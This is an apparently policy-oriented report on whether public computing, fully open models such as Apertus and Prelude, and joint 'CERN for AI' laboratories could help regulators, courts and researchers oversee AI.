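Oversight is not one of NAIRR's main measures of success either. Its official goals include advancing "AI interpretability, security, and trust", but the measures NSF suggested for the Operations Center were numbers of users, discoveries, patents, start-ups, jobs and conference papers. NSF also planned to evaluate the pilot in the 2026 fiscal year, but it limited the evaluation to a single question about one priority topic, which could easily leave the share of safety research unknown.

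### Whether a regulator or a court could use it

Regulators can apply to the pilot, because its call covers researchers at federal, state, local and tribal agencies, as well as those at universities, non-profits and small firms with federal grants, according to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility. That would include the Federal Trade Commission or a state attorney general's office, if the project counts as research and the chosen resource, which can have its own rules, is open to such users. The Food and Drug Administration and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI, are already NAIRR partner agencies.

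Courts probably cannot apply directly, because the call does not list them and American administrative law does not normally treat a court as an agency. A judge who wanted a study of how language models interpret statutes would have to rely on a university team. Foreign overseers such as Britain's AISI are ineligible because applicants must be based in the United States.

NAIRR suits an agency's research staff better than its investigators. The pilot's website publishes each award's title, holder and summary, so a company could learn that a regulator was preparing to test its products. Protection for confidential data varies between resources, which matters if the agency wants to search a company's internal documents. Some of the computers also belong to companies the agency might be investigating. The task force had planned secure facilities for legally protected data, with common rules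 across them, which would have met part of the need. A regulator could reasonably use NAIRR to develop a test on open-weight models, but it would need its own computers for a live case.

### Genesis and the British alternative

The US government is spending far more on using AI for science than on coordinating NAIRR. Federal agencies have committed over $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, led by the Energy Department, according to *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026). In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, announced 278 projects chosen from more than 5,000 applications. If the whole sum went to these projects, each would get about $18 million on average, roughly half of the NAIRR Operations Center's five-year budget.

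The two programmes pay for different things, so the gap does not prove that officials value one 140 times as much as the other. But Genesis is meant to speed up scientific research with AI, and a laboratory that uses a model to design a fusion reactor learns little about whether the model's developer is telling the truth. NAIRR may come to serve the same purpose. Bruch reports that Ashley Atkins, the Operations Center's deputy director, described NAIRR as specifically aligned with the Genesis Mission. This alignment could protect its funding, but researchers who study the risks of AI might then have to compete for computing time with projects closer to the government's priorities.

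Britain has tied its public computing more closely to oversight. Its AI Research Resource opened to proposals in July 2025, according to OpenMined. It runs mainly on two publicly funded supercomputers, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. When the government founded what is now AISI in November 2023, it promised the institute priority access to the resource, which it then described as a £300 million network. NAIRR's eligibility rules give no such priority to CAISI or any other overseer.

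The AI Security Institute (AISI) also funds outside researchers through a separate programme, the Alignment Project. It received more than 800 applications from 42 countries in the first round and selected 60. Unlike NAIRR, the Alignment Project pays for people's time as well as computing, and it supports only alignment research. A government that mainly wants independent knowledge of AI's dangers might get more of it from a targeted programme like this than from general access to supercomputers.

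### Whether the government should go further

Sitaraman and Pascal (2024), in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, regard NAIRR as a step in the right direction but too small, and "not truly public" because it depends on the dominant AI firms for computing and other resources. They want the federal government to build more data centres, train models on them, organise public data for that purpose and hire many more AI experts. Private companies would continue to operate, but under utility-style rules that might, for example, require a cloud provider to serve all customers on equal terms.

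Sitaraman and Pascal mainly argue that public AI would give the government more bargaining power with suppliers. A government with only one or a few suppliers may have to accept their prices and conditions, and a supplier might withhold a critical service over a political disagreement. They cite Elon Musk, who withheld his Starlink satellite service from a Ukrainian attack on Russian forces. With its own AI, the government could do the work itself when private offers were poor, and its experts could judge those offers better. They also argue on safety grounds that public employees and independent non-profit researchers need public facilities where they can build and test frontier models.

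Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist who has worked in government computing and the AI industry, rejects most of this. In *A critique of the call for public AI*, he writes that the plan's biggest obstacle is staff. Sitaraman and Pascal hope for "a more affordable mission-driven staff", but leading AI experts can earn more in industry than the US president, and many would dislike the slow pace of government. He also accuses them of ignoring decades of successful partnership between government and industry. NSF and the Energy Department already provide national supercomputers through contractors and technology companies, and much of the software used to train AI is open source.

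He also asks what would happen to a government data centre when Congress failed to pass a budget, since idle GPUs waste a great deal of money. He doubts that government supercomputers are reliable enough to finish training a trillion-parameter model. On safety, he argues that building public rivals to the leading private models just so researchers could inspect them would be far too expensive, and that the government should build trust with the companies instead.

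Lockwood works in the industry he is defending, and he dismisses the danger of dependence too quickly. He asks when a major technology firm has ever withheld a critical product over a political or policy difference, and doubts that a successful company would do so. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI early access, which shows that a public body can lose access it had come to expect, and partnership alone would not have prevented that. The case is not a clear example of what Lockwood asks for, because Anthropic's reasons are unknown and AISI belongs to a foreign government.

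Lockwood's points about staff and cost are stronger. Sitaraman and Pascal's plan would have the government compete with OpenAI and Google for the same few people, and frontier models have become no easier to match since 2024. These objections barely apply to NAIRR, which relies on university centres with experience running supercomputers, and Lockwood praises the programmes it depends on. His warning about budgets does apply to NAIRR, because the Operations Center's funding depends on Congress.

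The disagreement matters for oversight because the models available to researchers limit what they can learn with computing time. They can use NAIRR's machines to study an open-weight model in depth, but they cannot inspect the internals of Claude or GPT-6. Lockwood proposes cooperation with the developers, while Sitaraman and Pascal propose a public frontier model. Lockwood's objection about cost is much weaker against a smaller public model, built to be examined rather than to compete with the best private ones.

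## Second view: public models that anyone can inspect

Some supporters of public AI think computing time alone is not enough for oversight, because researchers would still be studying models that companies made in secret. A team with a million GPU hours can study DeepSeek-R1 in detail, but it cannot look up which documents the model learned a false claim from, or read the examples used to train it to refuse a question. These supporters want public institutions to build at least one capable model and publish the whole process, so that a regulator, a court's expert or a hostile critic can check any step without asking permission.

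Schlag (2026), a researcher at ETH Zurich who co-leads the Swiss model Apertus, complains in a set of slides that model behaviour is "authored by few behind closed doors". The slides list Apertus and the OpenEuroLLM models as fully open, alongside OLMo. Schlag's reasons for building such a model include legal compliance, reproducible science and control over where it runs, none of which requires the world's best model. Schlag also says the project is not meant to compete with private frontier models, in the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre's announcement of the latest version of Apertus (CSCS, 2026).

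### How Apertus was made

Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built the AI model Apertus (Latin for "open") with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), whose Alps supercomputer has 10,752 Nvidia GPUs. They released the first version in September 2025 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. The model's first technical report, *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025), describes the work in enough detail for others to repeat it.

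Most of the training text comes from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. The text covers 1,811 languages, and about 40 percent of it is not in English. The Apertus team removed material from websites that refuse AI crawlers in a file called robots.txt. Developers who respect these files usually follow the version in force on the day of the crawl. The team instead applied the January 2025 versions to pages collected since 2013, so a newspaper that began refusing AI crawlers in 2024 would have its older articles removed too. The team checked the million English-language sites with the most text and the million largest in other languages. This removed about 8 percent of the English tokens (words or pieces of words) and 4 percent of the rest.

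The rule has limits. The team treated a site's text as usable when it could not retrieve the site's robots.txt file. Robots.txt also applies only to the site that publishes it, so it does not help an author whose article somebody else has copied to another site.

The team also replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with neutral markers. In nine languages, it used classifiers to remove the 5 percent of documents most likely to be toxic. It did not filter text in the other 1,800 or so languages for toxicity.

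Filtering does not stop a model from memorising the text that remains, so the team also changed the training method. Ordinary pretraining corrects the model's guess at every token. The "Goldfish loss" skips about one token in fifty, chosen by a calculation on the 50 tokens before it. It therefore skips the same tokens each time a passage is repeated, and the model is never trained to reproduce the passage without gaps. To test this, the team planted passages from out-of-copyright books in the training data, some of them 128 times, and later gave the model their openings. Its continuations generally resembled the originals no more than they resembled unseen books. The exceptions were 22 of 10,672 passages, all from much-copied works such as Shakespeare's plays and the Bible. Copies of these works differ slightly across the web, and a difference of one token can change which tokens the method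 skips. The planted passages are public, so anyone can repeat the test.

Pretraining Apertus took 15 trillion tokens and up to 4,096 GPUs, with more mathematics, code and high-quality text towards the end. The main run for the 70B model took about 6 million GPU hours, six times Voltage Park's gift to NAIRR. It used 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about two-thirds of the 10²⁵ FLOP that the largest models had passed by mid-2025. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that repeating the run would realistically take 4,096 GPUs 90 days, or nearly 9 million GPU hours including overheads. Very few overseers could afford to retrain Apertus to check the account of how it was made, although anyone is allowed to.

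### Who chose its values

In post-training, the team trained the model on roughly four million sample conversations and then adjusted it using scored answers. For ordinary questions, the scores came from an existing model that predicts which answers people prefer. For about 73,000 politically or morally controversial prompts, another AI model scored each answer from 1 to 9 for how well it followed the Swiss AI Charter, which the team wrote. The charter has 11 articles on matters such as preventing harm, respecting privacy and keeping humans in control.

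Publishing the charter lets critics dispute the model's intended values as well as its behaviour, but the public had only a small part in choosing those values. The team surveyed 163 Swiss residents, and on average 97 percent of those who took a side on an article agreed with it. Few people object to accuracy or preventing harm in the abstract, so the survey is weak evidence of how the Swiss would want a model to act when two principles conflict.

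The judge was Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. Outsiders can read the charter and the instructions that Qwen received, but Qwen is only open-weight, so nobody outside Alibaba can trace why it scored one answer about, for example, immigration higher than another. Many of the answers it scored also came from Qwen and Llama models. Although Apertus is fully open in the usual sense, some of its behaviour comes from models that are not.

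The team published the following under permissive licences:

- the weights of the finished models, and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training);
- the scripts that recreate the pretraining data, including every filter;
- the post-training data and code;
- the training code, and the tests used to evaluate the models.

### Version 1.5 and public access

Version 1.5 came out on 24 July 2026. The team continued pretraining the first version's models, the 8B on 4 trillion more tokens and the 70B on 2 trillion. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 70B received half the intended amount because the team wanted to save computing time for its next model. The new version accepts images and audio, has an optional "thinking" mode for harder problems, and can handle 262,144 tokens at once, four times as many as before. Users must accept a use policy to download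 it.

The checkpoints from successive stages of post-training may be the most useful addition for an examiner, who could put the same question to each and see at which stage the answer changed. A researcher could also use them to measure, at least for this one model, the drift from everyday usage that Curl and colleagues attribute to post-training.

Version 2.0 of Apertus is due in 2027, according to Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*. Its developers will have to keep justifying their use of Alps. Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads the Apertus community, acknowledged to Swissinfo that people disagree about how much public computing the project should receive. If a government backs both public computing for researchers and a public model, the two may compete for the same machines.

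Most people will never run a 70B model themselves, but they can use Apertus through the Public AI Inference Utility, which runs public models on its own infrastructure and is the official provider of Apertus outside Switzerland. Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) describes a chat site for the 70B model, a version of the 8B model that needs no login, and a platform for developers. In Switzerland, the telecoms company Swisscom offered the first version, according to Public AI's *With love, from Switzerland*, and CSCS now provides an interface for Swiss academics. The Utility makes it easy for a journalist or a party to a lawsuit to repeat someone else's test. A regulator with confidential questions would still do better to run the model itself.

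### OpenEuroLLM and Prelude 9B

OpenEuroLLM is a consortium of European companies and research institutions that began in February 2025 under Jan Hajič. The EU's Digital Europe Programme provides part of its funding. The consortium has no supercomputer of its own. In December 2025 it received over 10 million GPU hours on four European public machines, LUMI, Leonardo, Jupiter and MareNostrum 5 (OpenEuroLLM, 2025). This is more than Apertus 70B's main run used, but the hours have to cover a whole programme of models and experiments.

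The consortium released its first official model, Prelude 9B, on 3 December 2026. It trained the model on about 10 trillion tokens, using 1,024 GPUs on Leonardo, in Italy. By a common rule of thumb (six operations per weight for each token), training took about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a tenth of the compute for Apertus 70B. About 80 percent of the training data is English text, mathematics and code, and the rest is in the other languages. OpenEuroLLM also plans a model with 32 billion weights.

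The release includes the weights, code, logs, data, intermediate checkpoints and test results. However, OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B* says the data for the "annealing" phase is still to come. In this last part of pretraining, the adjustments to the weights get smaller, and developers often switch to their best data, as the Apertus team did. Until the annealing data is released, outsiders cannot fully check what Prelude was trained on.

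Prelude has had no post-training, although a post-trained version is due within weeks. It continues text rather than answering questions, and it has no refusals or safety filters. This makes it unsuitable for a court but useful to researchers who want to see what a model learns from text alone. The consortium also posted checkpoints during training, so outsiders could follow the model's development before its release.

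Prelude and Apertus have different builders, but they are not fully independent because both draw on some of the same public collections, including StarCoder for code, and FineMath and MegaMath for mathematics. An error in one of these collections could affect both models, so an overseer should not treat agreement between them as two separate confirmations.

### Tracing an answer to its sources

Suppose a model makes a damaging claim about a real person, and a court's expert wants to know whether the claim was in its training data. The Allen Institute built a tool for this kind of question, which Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, designed to search trillions of training tokens. It relies on a suffix array, an index that sorts every position in the training text by the words that follow it, so that software can find a phrase much as a reader finds a word in a dictionary.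 A trace goes through these steps:

1. The software splits the model's answer into tokens.
2. Starting from each word, it looks up the longest run of tokens that appears in exactly the same form in the training data.
3. It adjusts the ends of these runs so that they do not break words.
4. It discards any run that lies inside a longer one.
5. It retrieves documents that contain the remaining runs, and ranks them.

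*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of an answer about the singer Celine Dion. The parts that match text in the model's training data include her date of birth and most of a sentence about her winning the 1988 Eurovision Song Contest. An examiner could open the documents behind each match and check whether they are reliable. With an open-weight model such as DeepSeek-R1, the examiner cannot look for matches because its training data is not available to search.

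A match shows that the words were in the training data, but not that a particular document caused the answer. OLMoTrace also misses paraphrases. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested whether it could find the original source of computer code after the variables were renamed. OLMoTrace did well on very short snippets, but on those longer than 15 tokens it scored about 30 to 45 percentage points below a rival method on a measure of how high the true source ranked.

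The Goldfish loss makes Apertus less likely to repeat its training text, so exact matching would probably find fewer long runs of matching text in its answers. The loss protects authors, but it would then also make their influence harder to trace.

A more flexible search can make up for some of this. In *Getting Your Indices in a Row*, Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues (2025) built an index of Apertus's training data that also finds near matches and combinations of terms. They searched it for slurs and obscenities in several languages, and for 17 chemical terms from a book on making chemical weapons. They argue that examining the data is the only reliable way to make a downloadable model safe, because anyone with the weights can train away its refusals.

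Their index covers 8.6 trillion of the 15.2 trillion tokens, so a search that finds nothing does not prove that the model was not trained on the material. All four researchers are also listed as contributors to Apertus, and they built the index on Alps, so this was not an outside inspection. They have published their code, but an independent group would need a great deal of computing power and storage to repeat the work. Inspectable models therefore make public computing for researchers more valuable.

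### Bias in an open model

Journalists soon found stereotypes in Apertus. For *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts*, Swissinfo asked the model to describe a single person who works in engineering and plays video games, and it described a 30-year-old man born in Zurich. When asked for a cleaner with three children who loves to cook, it described a 40-year-old Puerto Rican woman named Maria Rodriguez.

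Two answers cannot show how biased a model is. Apertus's developers ran a broader test with BBQ, a set of questions designed to bring out social stereotypes, and reported that it did about as well as other fully open models and slightly worse than the best open-weight ones. Bias is also common in other models. The University of Edinburgh's *Gendered by Design* describes a test of 24 language models, including EuroLLM, another open European model, on 71,000 sentences in 30 languages. The models linked women most strongly with beauty, empathy and neatness, and men with toughness, strength, leadership and professionalism.

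Openness does not appear to change a model's political leaning either. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 models a questionnaire written for Swiss voters. The models clustered to the left of the average member of parliament, and the 26 open models did not differ significantly from the 40 closed ones.

The data filters were unlikely to remove such stereotypes because they looked for toxic documents, and an article can portray every engineer as a man without being toxic. Bettina Messmer, one of the main developers, told Swissinfo that the first version did not specifically address gender inclusivity and that the team would be interested in working with experts on later versions. Bianca Prietl, a professor of gender studies at the University of Basel, replied that developers should treat these issues as central from the start and that open training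 data is not enough.

Prietl is right that publication does not correct anything. The reporters found the stereotypes by asking questions, which also works on closed chatbots, and they got similar results from ChatGPT. Openness helps when somebody wants to find the cause. With Apertus, a researcher can count how often cleaners in the training text are foreign women and check whether the stereotype was present before post-training. If it was, changing the sample conversations might only hide it. A regulator investigating a closed model would have to trust the company on both points or legally compel it to provide the evidence.

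### What openness costs in data

The main objection to this view is that a fully open model has less training data available. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which has adapted Apertus for Southeast Asian languages, told Swissinfo that "being truly open-source means being unlikely to use some data", and that performance suffers. Damiano Binaghi of Artificialy, a Swiss company that builds services with Apertus, agrees. Private developers often use licensed or undisclosed material, whereas Apertus relies on public data that others can verify.

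The Apertus team measured some of the performance lost by excluding data. It fine-tuned an unfinished 8B model on a popular collection of sample conversations, then repeated this without the conversations whose licences were too restrictive. The average score on 13 tests fell from 0.443 to 0.417. On one version of a general knowledge test, the score fell from 0.513 to 0.253, although a measure of truthfulness improved. The experiment covered only post-training data, so it does not show the effect of removing websites from pretraining. Apertus still trails open-weight models of similar size in programming, mathematics and reasoning, but it was also trained with less computing power than many of them, and nobody has separated that effect from the effect of the data restrictions.

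The objection combines two different restrictions. A developer that publishes its data cannot include material it has no right to share, such as a newspaper archive licensed only for training. Honouring refusals retroactively is a separate choice that any developer can make or decline, whether or not it publishes its data. How much data this removes depends heavily on the exact rule. For one huge collection of web pages with images, Xu and colleagues chose to exclude sites known to refuse crawlers, which removed about 2 percent. The stricter alternative, keeping only sites whose robots.txt file was on record, would have removed about 96 percent. The team could not apply site owners' refusals to some other image collections because those do not record the page on which a picture appeared.

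Hernández-Cano and colleagues accept that responsible development reduces performance. Binaghi thinks the gap in quality can be small and that verifiable data strengthens a country's digital independence, though his company has a commercial interest in Apertus. Teo's decision may be better evidence. AI Singapore chose Apertus despite the drawback because its researchers needed to know exactly what had gone into the model. An overseer who wants to trace a claim or find the origin of a bias has the same need, and a slightly higher score on a general knowledge test would not make up for missing records. The objection is much stronger when an overseer wants a model to do difficult work, such as analysing a company's code.

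Developers can also make up for scarce data by generating more. In May 2025, a European programme granted 3 million GPU hours on Leonardo to OpenEuroLLM's *MultiSynt* (2025), a project to produce open synthetic text in many languages. Prelude's training data includes some of this text. The Apertus team used open-weight models to write new captions for images whose descriptions were missing or uninformative. Xu and colleagues warn that these captions can contain factual errors. An examiner can find such a caption in the published data but cannot trace its error to the training data of the model that wrote it.

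## Third view: a joint public laboratory

Even with a national supercomputer, the Apertus team had to ration its computing time. Supporters of a joint public laboratory think projects of this size will always trail the leading companies. They want several governments to pool their money, machines and researchers in one institution, because they see no other way to produce public models near the frontier. They usually call it a "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory on the Franco-Swiss border.

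Their main argument is about scale. *CERN for AI*, a 2024 plan by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues from the think tank now called the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), counted some 32,000 AI chips in the EU's eight shared supercomputers, most of them from older generations, while Microsoft was reportedly aiming for 1.8 million by the end of that year. Europe was also losing AI researchers. Only 71 percent of those who attended graduate school in Europe went on to work there. Private European investment has not closed the gap. McNeil (2026), in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*, notes that the French company Mistral runs one of the EU's largest AI data centres but has not kept pace with OpenAI or DeepSeek.

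Juijn and colleagues add a safety argument. Nobody yet knows how to make frontier AI reliable, and they think the EU cannot leave that problem to foreign companies or solve it through regulation alone. A joint laboratory would employ people who had trained models comparable to those regulators have to judge, which neither NAIRR nor Apertus can offer. But the laboratory could build such models without letting any regulator, court or outside researcher examine them, so its usefulness for oversight depends heavily on its terms of access.

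### How the real CERN works

Twelve European states founded CERN in 1954 to share accelerators that few of them could afford alone. It now has 25 members. Each sends two delegates to the governing Council, one representing its government and one its scientists, but has a single vote however much it pays. Most decisions need only a simple majority, although the delegates usually look for consensus. The Council appoints the director-general.

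CERN's members pay roughly in proportion to their national income, and Germany, the largest contributor, covers about a fifth of the total. The budget is around 1.3 billion Swiss francs (€1.4 billion) a year. This steady income lets CERN plan over decades. For example, its Council approved the Large Hadron Collider, its largest machine, in 1994, and the first beams circulated in 2008.

CERN has fewer than 3,000 staff, who mainly build and run the accelerators. More than 10,000 visiting physicists use them, and most work for outside universities and institutes, which also pay much of the cost of the detectors. The founding convention rules out military work and requires CERN to publish its results.

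Much of CERN's model would be hard to copy. CERN's members lose little by publishing because particle physics has no customers, whereas a frontier model is valuable to companies and can help someone break into computer networks. AI chips also go out of date within a few years, while a collider stays useful for decades. An AI laboratory may also need to make decisions faster. CFG's *Frontier AI Initiative* recommends that a European laboratory move away from consensus-based governance.

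Of CERN's features, its openness to visiting researchers would help overseers most. A similar AI laboratory would run the large machines and models, and outside teams would use them to study their own questions. A university group working for a regulator could then test a frontier-scale model without asking a company for access.

### Four versions of the idea

The label covers very different projects. The Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank, found it applied to 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects. Some are public rivals to the commercial laboratories, and others are institutes for testing models, plans to give Europe more computing power, or joint efforts to build the most advanced AI.

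Juijn and colleagues have one of the most detailed plans. They want the EU to spend €30–35 billion on computing over three years, which is seven or eight times CERN's whole budget for the same period. McNeil reports that the EU now hopes to raise €30 billion for seven data centres with at least 100,000 AI chips each, which works out to about €43,000 per chip. At that price, Juijn and colleagues' budget would buy roughly 700,000 to 800,000 chips. When their plan came out, Elon Musk's company xAI had just switched on a cluster of 100,000 chips.

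The researchers would work at one central site, with one to five separate computing centres. EU countries would be the core members, and like-minded countries outside the EU could join. Companies could contribute money after rigorous screening and build products on the laboratory's basic research. Juijn and colleagues want the laboratory to publish its work where that is responsible and to protect the rest at several levels of security.

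This version would mainly serve European science, industry and security, but it could also help official overseers a good deal. Trustworthy AI is its core mission, so its researchers would develop tests and safeguards that the EU's AI Office could adopt. The security levels would restrict access for everyone else. A court's expert or a journalist would probably be unable to use the most capable models, and would depend on the laboratory's permission much as they now depend on Anthropic's.

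Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens, computer scientists who helped found the European research network CLAIRE, have argued since 2018 for a single large research centre linked to laboratories across the continent. It would have computing power on the scale of a big technology company's. Their version is the closest to the real CERN, because it would be an academic institution where researchers from many countries would meet, work for a time and publish. Its members would be European, and its purpose would be to keep talent in public research and develop AI that serves people.

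The centre would exist primarily for science. Overseers would benefit indirectly, since anyone could read its results and a court could call on its staff as expert witnesses who did not work for a frontier developer. It would have no particular duty to examine companies' products, and a regulator with an urgent case might have to wait behind other users.

In December 2024, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, proposed a much larger civilian project in which many countries and companies would pool their resources to develop advanced AI safely and in the interest of the whole world. The work might be spread over several sites. Unlike CFG's laboratory, which would compete with the frontier developers, this project would include them. He argues that companies and countries racing each other have reasons to neglect safety and security, and that partners in a joint project would have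 fewer. The project would need very tight security, because its model weights would be among the most valuable files in the world.

Brundage's version would change overseers' work more than it would give them the means to do it. Participating governments would see the most advanced work from the inside, and there would be fewer developers to watch. But someone would have to check the joint project. An outside examiner could no longer compare its models with a rival's or hire experts from a competing company, and a country that had not joined would depend completely on the project.

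Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has sketched a "CERN for AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI with the full range of human mental abilities). Researchers from many countries would work together on the last steps towards AGI and try to make them as safe as possible. He would pair this laboratory with a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency to watch for unsafe projects, and with a third institution in which countries would decide how to use the technology.

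The laboratory would work on safety science, and the monitoring agency would do the oversight. Separating them makes sense, because a laboratory that builds AI is badly placed to judge its own work or its competitors'. But Hassabis has a stake in the design, since a collaboration on the last steps to AGI would presumably include the company he runs.

### RAISE and the Frontier AI Grand Challenge

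European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen promised in 2024 to set up a European AI research council that would pool resources as CERN does. The Commission took a far smaller first step on 3 November 2025, when it launched the pilot of RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, at a summit in Copenhagen. The European Commission's *Commission launches ‘Resource for AI Science in Europe’* (2025) describes RAISE as a virtual institute that brings together resources for developing AI and applying it to scientific problems such as cancer treatment.

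The pilot has €107 million from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, according to the European Commission. CERN spends about that much in a month. The Commission intends to expand RAISE in the next EU budget, which starts in 2028. CFG's *RAISE the bar* calls for institutional independence and a central site for its researchers, both of which a virtual institute lacks. For now RAISE serves scientists who want to use AI, and overseers would benefit only from projects that study AI itself.

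The Frontier AI Grand Challenge, which opened in February 2026, is meant to produce a model. The European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026) announced on 19 June that the winner was EUROPA, a European consortium led by the Italian company Domyn. EUROPA is to train an open-source model that covers all 24 official EU languages and has more than 400 billion weights, nearly six times as many as the largest Apertus model.

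Such a model needs more than one country's spare computing time. If it used all 400 billion weights for every token and trained on 15 trillion tokens, the same number as Apertus, training would take roughly 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At the speed the Apertus team achieved, that is about 32 million GPU hours, or about three times what OpenEuroLLM received for its whole programme. The consortium could greatly reduce this with a design that uses only some of the weights for each token, as DeepSeek-R1 does.

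EUROPA is the most likely of Europe's current projects to give overseers a large model that they can run themselves, though few could do so cheaply. At the usual two bytes per weight, the model would take up 800 gigabytes, more than the combined memory of eight H100 chips, so a court would need a substantial server or a trusted host. Overseers would also need to know whether "open-source" here means fully open or only open-weight.

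### The gigafactories

The EU's largest spending plan is for computing. On 30 July 2026 the Commission invited bids to build up to seven "AI gigafactories", data centres about four times as powerful as those the EU has now. McNeil reports that the Commission is offering €10 billion in public funding and hopes to attract another €20 billion from private investors.

The EU would pay at most half of the €10 billion in public funding. eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories* reports that up to four projects could receive as much as €500 million each from the EU, and three larger ones up to €1 billion each. National governments would presumably supply the other €5 billion. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (Stan, 2026) put the money actually committed at about €1 billion. Bidding closed on 12 November, and the Commission expects to choose the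 winners early in 2027. The sites should open within 18 months of the contracts being signed, so the first are unlikely to be running before late 2028.

The bidders are consortia that can include technology companies, cloud providers, investors and public organisations. In *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment*, the Commission said its goal was for every company, not only the biggest, to have access to large-scale computing. The announcement emphasised complex industrial uses, along with medicine and science. The gigafactories are therefore closer to a subsidised cloud service than to CERN. They have no shared research programme or joint staff of scientists.

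The gigafactories could still make a great difference to overseers if governments reserved some of the computing time for oversight. Public money would cover a third of the planned cost, and if public users received a third of the computing time in return, they would have the equivalent of more than 230,000 chips. One percent of that would be about 20 million GPU hours a year, enough to repeat the main training run of Apertus 70B three times. Britain has already promised its AI Security Institute priority on a public machine, and the EU could write a similar promise for its AI Office into the gigafactory contracts.

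The plan also addresses the fear of losing access, which grew after the June 2026 shutdown. The *Tender Specifications* (2026) require bidders to declare who owns and controls them, and the accompanying guidance explains when a company counts as controlled from outside the EU. A foreign government would find it harder to switch off a site with European owners. The site's hardware would still come mainly from abroad, since the Commission has signed letters of intent with the American chip designers AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm.

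Running costs are another difficulty. McNeil cites a Commission report that electricity in the EU can cost two or three times as much as in the United States and China. A one-off grant doesn't solve this problem, and a site that must cover its costs by serving commercial customers may be reluctant to give regulators much time.

### The European Future AI Initiative

The European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) is the newest project and the one that most resembles a joint laboratory. European leaders launched it on 2 December 2026 at a technology summit in Paris. It seems to have grown out of a "European Frontier AI initiative" that France, Germany and the Commission announced in November 2025. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *Europe’s planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers* that the earlier initiative was due to launch in late March, so EFAI probably began about eight months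 late. The laboratory should start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

The terms of the launch appear in the Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), from the French president's office:

- **Members:** Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland, with the European Commission.
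- **Money:** more than €1 billion to start. Private founding partners, including the chip designer AMD and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the group that owns Lidl, have committed €800 million over five years.
- **Computing:** the participating countries plan to give access to public machines, amounting to 100 million GPU hours a year for five years.
- **Legal form:** a non-profit laboratory under a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), whose approval the Commission has promised to speed up.
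- **Research aim:** breakthroughs "beyond large language models", based on open science, in projects too long-term for venture capital and too demanding for university laboratories.

The EU created the EDIC in 2022 so that three or more member states could run a digital project together as one legal entity. Private bodies can join, but the member states must hold a majority of the votes however much the others pay. This matters for EFAI's independence, because companies appear to be supplying up to four-fifths of its initial funding.

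The public contribution is larger than the cash alone. A hundred million GPU hours a year equals about 11,400 chips running day and night, which would cost nearly €500 million at the gigafactories' price per chip. Each year's allocation would cover 16 training runs the size of Apertus 70B's main run, or a single model trained with around 10²⁶ FLOP at the same efficiency.

EFAI is nevertheless a small version of what supporters of a joint laboratory have asked for. Its opening funds and one set of chips of that size would together be worth around €1.5 billion, about a twentieth of CFG's budget, and the money has to last five years instead of three. The set of chips is about a ninth the size of the cluster xAI was already running in 2024.

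The founders may be trying to avoid competing where they would lose. MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* lists the earlier initiative's first priorities as reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), agents that carry out tasks on their own, AI for robots and other machines, and "world models", which predict how an environment will change. A small laboratory has a better chance of leading in a new line of research than of matching OpenAI at its current work. This is a drawback for overseers, at least in the next few years, because a laboratory that focuses on research beyond language models is unlikely to supply the public counterpart to Claude or GPT-6 that they would find most useful.

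According to the Élysée, EFAI should keep talented researchers in Europe and produce a new generation of start-ups, which makes it an institution for science and industry. Overseers could still gain from its published research and from staff who later join the AI Office. But open science does not by itself oblige a laboratory to release weights or training data, so overseers would need EFAI's statutes to require it. The founders also do not include Switzerland, which built Apertus, or Britain, whose AI Security Institute has more experience testing frontier models than any EU body.

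Germany is also trying the opposite method. In July 2026 its agency for breakthrough innovation, SPRIND (2026), chose ten teams from five European countries to start competing AI laboratories. Each can receive up to €26.5 million. The challenge has €125 million in total, so at most four teams could get the full amount, and the agency will presumably drop the weaker ones along the way. If one of the teams makes a leading model on that budget, that will be evidence against the claim that Europe has to pool everything in one place. But the public would not own the result, since the teams are private and SPRIND takes no stake in them.

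### The argument for an inspection agency instead

Some people who want binding international limits on AI regard a CERN for AI as a distraction. They want governments to agree first on "red lines", things that no developer may build or allow its systems to do, and then to create an agency to verify compliance. The agency would be modelled on the IAEA, whose inspectors check that states are not diverting nuclear material into weapons.

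These critics consider three forms a CERN for AI could take. They think merging all the leading companies' work and halting development elsewhere would do the most for safety, but they doubt that such fierce rivals would ever agree to it. A new public laboratory is politically realistic, but they expect its models to be two or three generations behind, so the leading companies would carry on as before. A centre devoted to safety research would produce new knowledge, but it could not make companies use it.

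The argument assumes that AI is dangerous mainly because governments lack the will and the means to enforce limits, so more research would change little. It also assumes that catastrophic harm could come within months or a few years, too soon for an institution to mature.

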